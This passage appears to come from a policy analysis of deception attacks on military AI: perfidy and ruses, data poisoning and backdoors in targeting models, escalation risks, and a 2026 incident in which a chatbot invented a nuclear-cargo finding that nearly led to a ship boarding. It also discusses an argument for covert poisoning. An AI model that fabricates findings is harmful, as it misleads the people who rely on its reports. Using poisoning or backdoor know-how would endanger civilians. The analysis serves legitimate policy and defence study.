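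The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text appears to have become public by early December. Yearly reviews make sense for technology that changes this fast. Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, and noted that the same memorandum seeks to remove barriers to rapid deployment and to adapt commercial and open-source AI.

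Responsibility for testing is also changing. On 30 September the Pentagon began preparing a possible new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says one joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests. Combining these jobs could get test results to users quickly, but it would let an organisation under pressure to field drones judge whether they are ready. A red team that reports to someone outside that organisation would reduce this conflict of interest.

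Britain's main rules, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024 as JSP 936, cover military AI in general, not just weapons. They ask project teams to manage safety and security throughout a system's life but let the teams decide much of the detail of testing. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI also call for testing security and robustness throughout a system's life, and its 2024 AI strategy proposed closer cooperation on testing. But each member state approves its own weapons, so two allies could field the same drone after one had tested it against a determined red team and the other had checked only its accuracy.

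## What are the legal limits and the risks of escalation?

An army that uses an autonomous weapon must follow rules on testing it, and the law of armed conflict limits how an enemy may deceive the weapon. Camouflage is lawful even if designed to fool only software. Posing as an ambulance to get close enough to kill is unlawful, but lawyers disagree about whether the ban applies when no human sees the disguise. They also disagree about who is responsible when a deceived weapon hits civilians. Even a lawful deception can be dangerous if it leads a nuclear power to misjudge a rival.

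### Ruses and perfidy

A ruse of war is a deception that breaks no rule of the law of armed conflict. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation among permitted ruses.

Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, such as a medic or a surrendering soldier, with the intent to betray that belief. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The United States has not joined the treaty, and its law of war manual says that such deception may be lawful for some purposes, including capturing enemy soldiers. The matching war crime in the International Criminal Court's statute covers killing and wounding but not capture, according to Case Matrix Network, a legal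 reference site.

Russia's striped trucks are clearly a ruse, because the stripes are meant to confuse software and not to claim legal protection. A detector might label a striped truck "civilian bus", but the soldiers who painted it would have no way of knowing that. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) suggests that an intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when the deceiver deliberately produces a protected label than when any wrong label would do.

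### An ambulance that only software can see

Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck misuses a protected emblem, whether a person or a machine sees it. The harder case is a truck that looks ordinary to people but carries a pattern or sends a signal that makes enemy software label it an ambulance.

Kwik leaned towards the view that this is not perfidy, because the treaty refers to leading an adversary to believe something and a machine only executes its programming. The case for perfidy would be stronger if the pattern led a human operator to cancel a strike. Two years later, Kwik and the legal scholars Samuel White and Dora Velenczei took a broader view of perfidy in Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits medical identification codes. The enemy's software classes the convoy as protected and holds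 fire, and the convoy then releases attack drones that kill the defenders. They argue that this is perfidy because the software relied on the signal in practice, whether or not it can believe anything. They would say the same of apparently random noise that the software had learned to associate with medical convoys.

Their best argument is that the more reliably an army's software spares ambulances, the easier it is to exploit by imitating one. If the law allowed that, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore medical signals, which would endanger real ambulances. Their reading fits the purpose of the ban better than Kwik's earlier one, although it stretches the meaning of "believe". The idea is older than modern AI. *Internet Attacks*, a paper from 2001, said that making enemy information systems identify American military targets as neutral would be perfidy.

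Disguising an ammunition truck as an ambulance wouldn't breach the main ban in Article 37 if the truck only delivers its ammunition and nobody uses the deception to kill, injure or capture an enemy. It might still breach the ban on misusing emblems.

Intent would be hard to prove. A government could say that its system had discovered the trick by itself during training. For a computed pattern, the best evidence might be the code that produced it, because the attacker has to specify the goal there. Code that lowers the score for "truck" suggests camouflage, while raising the score for "ambulance" suggests perfidy. Investigators would need access to that code, which the attacker has reason to delete.

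### Who is responsible when a deceived weapon hits civilians?

The legal limits depend on who carried out the "attack", which in law means an act of violence against an opponent. An attacker must check that the target is lawful, take precautions, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone who deceives a weapon without attacking has lighter duties. They must still take constant care to spare civilians but don't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

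The army that fires a weapon is normally the attacker, even if an enemy ruse makes the weapon miss. Kwik argues that a deception can itself be an attack, depending on what the deceiver intended or could foresee.

| What the deceiver wants the enemy weapon to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| Hit its own side | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if the deceiver can foresee harm |
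| Miss the deceiver's forces | Usually not |
| Make any kind of mistake | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The third row is the most disputed. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 set of rules by legal experts, transfers an attacker's duties to a hacker who intends to make a weapon strike indiscriminately, but apparently not to one who only foresees that it will. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly treats redirecting an enemy's fire as a "parry" if the deceiver doesn't choose what the fire hits. Kwik would also hold the deceiver responsible for foreseeable harm, because a careful owner may be unable to detect the deception before the weapon fires.

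In the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect military targets and didn't want the houses destroyed. On Boothby's view, the deception looks like a parry. Under Kwik's test, which relies on later law, the British would have had to weigh the danger to the people living there.

Whether poisoning training data counts as an attack depends heavily on what the poisoner knows. Someone who teaches a model that buses are tanks so that it will fire on buses is attacking civilians, which may be a war crime. Someone who tries to make a weapon guarding a busy town waste ammunition can foresee that some shots will hit residents. But if the poisoner only makes a model more eager to fire, and the enemy has not yet decided where to use it, Kwik considers the harm too uncertain to count as foreseeable.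 A backdoor is more likely to qualify as an attack because the person who plants it controls when the error happens.

This is a sensible way to judge individual blame, but it awkwardly places the lightest duties on the poisoner who knows least about where the damage will occur, even though the damage may be just as bad.

Whether or not an enemy has broken the law, the weapon's owner has to test and monitor the weapon and intervene if it becomes dangerous to civilians.

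### The case for covert poisoning

In Articles of War, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, Major Aaron Conti argued for poisoning rivals' military AI. He proposed doing this under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action, so the president would have to approve each operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead, with technical help from the armed forces, and could begin in peacetime.

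Conti's main argument is that poisoning takes fairly few resources, while looking for it takes many, and that an enemy that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions. Even if it keeps using the software, the errors from poisoning will make its forces less effective. He recommends following the principles of the law of armed conflict as policy even where they don't legally apply. Under that policy, planners would poison only military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

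That safeguard requires more precision than poisoners have shown. In the Dutch test on military vehicles, many of the poisoned detectors made the planted mistake as often without the trigger as with it, so a weapon with such a fault could fire on civilian cars at any time. Conti also counts "misfires" among the benefits of poisoning, but a misfire may hit a civilian. He acknowledges that an enemy could blame the United States for civilian deaths, and that the country's own reliance on open, commercial and foreign data exposes it to retaliation.

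Approval under American law also doesn't make an operation lawful internationally. White points out in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that the law of armed conflict usually doesn't apply yet when someone poisons the data, and doesn't apply retroactively once war begins.

To fill the gap, White suggests the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that humanitarian principles still protect people in cases treaties don't cover. Before poisoning data, a state would ask whether harm to civilians is foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the systems involved, and whether it could undo the damage. The damage from Conti's plan would be hard to undo, since poisoned data can spread to medical or humanitarian systems and is difficult to remove. But lawyers disagree about what the clause requires, and most think it applies only in armed conflict. White concedes that it offers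 no way to identify a culprit or enforce compliance.

### How a deception could escalate a crisis

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution between states. It argues that research on AI's strategic effects has mostly assumed that the systems work, so proposals for governing military AI rarely deal with sabotage.

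Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguish three kinds of escalation in a 2025 paper. A state may escalate deliberately, cross a rival's threshold without expecting to, or escalate by accident through a mistaken or unauthorised act. Deception could contribute to any of the three.

The most obvious danger is a false alarm. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) warns that compromised surveillance feeding into nuclear command could create a false impression of an imminent attack. This could also happen without anyone intending it. An army that puts out twenty inflatable launchers to distract drones can't stop the enemy's strategic warning system from counting them too, and twenty launchers apparently leaving their base may look like preparation for war.

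A missed movement has less predictable effects. If a government discovers that its software failed to detect launchers leaving their base days ago, it may conclude that the other side hid them in order to attack. But hiding launchers can also make a crisis safer, because a country that expects its nuclear forces to survive a first strike has less reason to use them early. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that autonomous systems able to find those forces will weaken a country's confidence that they would survive. Fooling such a system could help restore that confidence.

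Conti hopes to weaken trust in warning systems, which is useful to an enemy in an ordinary war but much riskier between nuclear powers. A government that distrusts its warning systems might wait for confirmation, which would be safer, but it might also strike first for fear of missing a real attack.

Secret sabotage can also distort deterrence. Suppose one country has planted a backdoor in another's air defences. The attacker expects the defences to fail, while their owner expects them to work, so both may be too confident about winning. The attacker can't correct the owner's belief without revealing the backdoor and losing it.

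An attack can be hard to tell from a malfunction. Suppose a warning system makes a serious error about once a month for ordinary reasons, and its owner thinks an enemy would cause one such error a year in peacetime. On those estimates, the chance that a given error is sabotage is 1/13, or about 8%. In a crisis, the owner may expect the enemy to cause one error a month, which raises the chance to 50%, even if the error itself is identical. A government is therefore most likely to blame an enemy for an ordinary fault during a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous.

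### The Chinese ship

A false report almost led the US to board a Chinese ship, a case Homeland Security News Wire used to illustrate the danger of combining data sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 18 September 2026) attributes the details to a CNN investigation based on four anonymous sources.

The incident happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Aircraft were in the air and armed teams were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and stopped the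 operation.

None of the accounts reports deliberate manipulation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the chatbot made up the finding and that CNN's sources knew of earlier, similar errors. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The incident is therefore evidence about how people handle AI reports, and only indirectly about sabotage.

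The incident suggests what a saboteur could exploit. The official format made the finding look reliable, and commanders treated it as accurate. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that American agencies have no single standard for checking what such tools produce. The check that stopped the operation might have been less effective against an enemy. An official can expose a chatbot's invention by going back to the original intelligence and finding no source for it, but if an enemy had planted a false cargo manifest, the original intelligence would have supported the false finding.

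### Are these risks new?

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI creates the same kinds of vulnerabilities as existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once armies depend on it. Its speed and opacity leave more room for human error and misjudgement, and its complexity makes foreign interference harder to tell from an ordinary failure. The study considers people the most vulnerable part of the system, which fits the case of the Chinese ship.

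Workshop participants also ranked possible responses to a hypothetical attack by a mass of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics unacceptable over NATO territory. The study concludes that governments will respond to the damage and casualties, whether or not AI was involved.

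That is plausible for an open attack, where everyone can see the drones and the damage. The workshop scenario is a much weaker guide to how a government would respond to a false warning before any damage has occurred, when its decision depends on whether it believes its own systems. The claim that nothing is new in kind also understates how hard an evasion attack can be to detect. Such an attack may involve no intruder or faulty code, so a clean security check wouldn't show that the warning was right.

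### Satellites that react to a threat

There is less time for such checks in orbit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (2020), Hayden, Abel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States considered an AI system protecting a national security satellite in three situations: an unknown object suddenly approaches, a foreign satellite follows at a distance, or that satellite begins to close in. The system would identify the object, estimate the time left and suggest responses, and might carry one out itself. The researchers warned that it could misread the other satellite's behaviour or leave people too little time to communicate. They described possible designs but had not tested any.

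Suppose the follower is 50 kilometres away and closing at 10 metres a second. If we ignore the curve of the orbits, it will arrive in 83 minutes, so operators may be able to contact their satellite first. If manipulated camera input or a false tracking record makes the speed look ten times higher, the software will calculate about eight minutes and may act without them.

How a satellite responds matters more than how quickly it decides. Moving away uses fuel and may interrupt the satellite's work, but operators can usually bring it back. Jamming or damaging the other satellite could start a conflict. The danger is greatest when the satellite also has a nuclear role. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and that a country might respond to a cyberattack on such a system as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.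 Even a harmless evasive turn could leave the owner without part of its missile warning when it already believed it was under threat. Satellites should therefore automatically make only moves that operators can reverse, and warning satellites need a backup that keeps watching the same area even for those moves.

### Which restraints could anyone verify?

A ban on using false machine-readable signals to disguise vehicles as ambulances would be the easiest to check. A captured vehicle that transmits medical codes while carrying weapons is physical evidence, like a tank with a red cross on it. States could declare that Article 37 covers such vehicles without negotiating a new treaty. Disguises that only a particular model recognises would be harder to prove, because investigators would need a copy of the model as well as the vehicle.

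*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes treaties or norms that define when training data, models and computers count as military objectives. Planners would then know which shared datasets were off limits. The paper also proposes that research institutions disclose military funding and keep civilian and military models separate, which outsiders could partly check. Compliance with a ban on poisoning would be much harder to verify. Hashes can show that somebody has changed a public dataset, but not who did it, and a planted fault can look accidental. Military datasets are secret, so outsiders couldn't check them at all.

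Kwik's rule on foreseeable harm has a similar weakness, because usually only the weapon's owner has the records that show why it fired. An owner whose weapon has killed civilians has a motive to blame enemy deception. Requiring armies to keep those records would help a later inquiry only if the armies agreed to hand them over.

Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI. Saltini would go further and keep AI out of critical nuclear command functions. Rivals can't inspect each other's command software, so they would have to take either promise largely on trust. Human control helps only if the person has information the deception hasn't affected. In the case of the Chinese ship, people made every decision, and the operation still got as far as launching aircraft.

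Safeguards that a state adopts for its own protection don't need verification. The Atlantic Council study recommends more varied early-warning systems, rehearsed backup communications and better AI training for commanders. A government could also refuse to act on an AI-assisted warning until someone has traced it to its original sources and found supporting evidence from a separate sensor. These checks would take time, and a clever enemy might deceive both sensors. But a state can introduce them without waiting for its rivals, and they would guard against ordinary malfunctions as well as sabotage.
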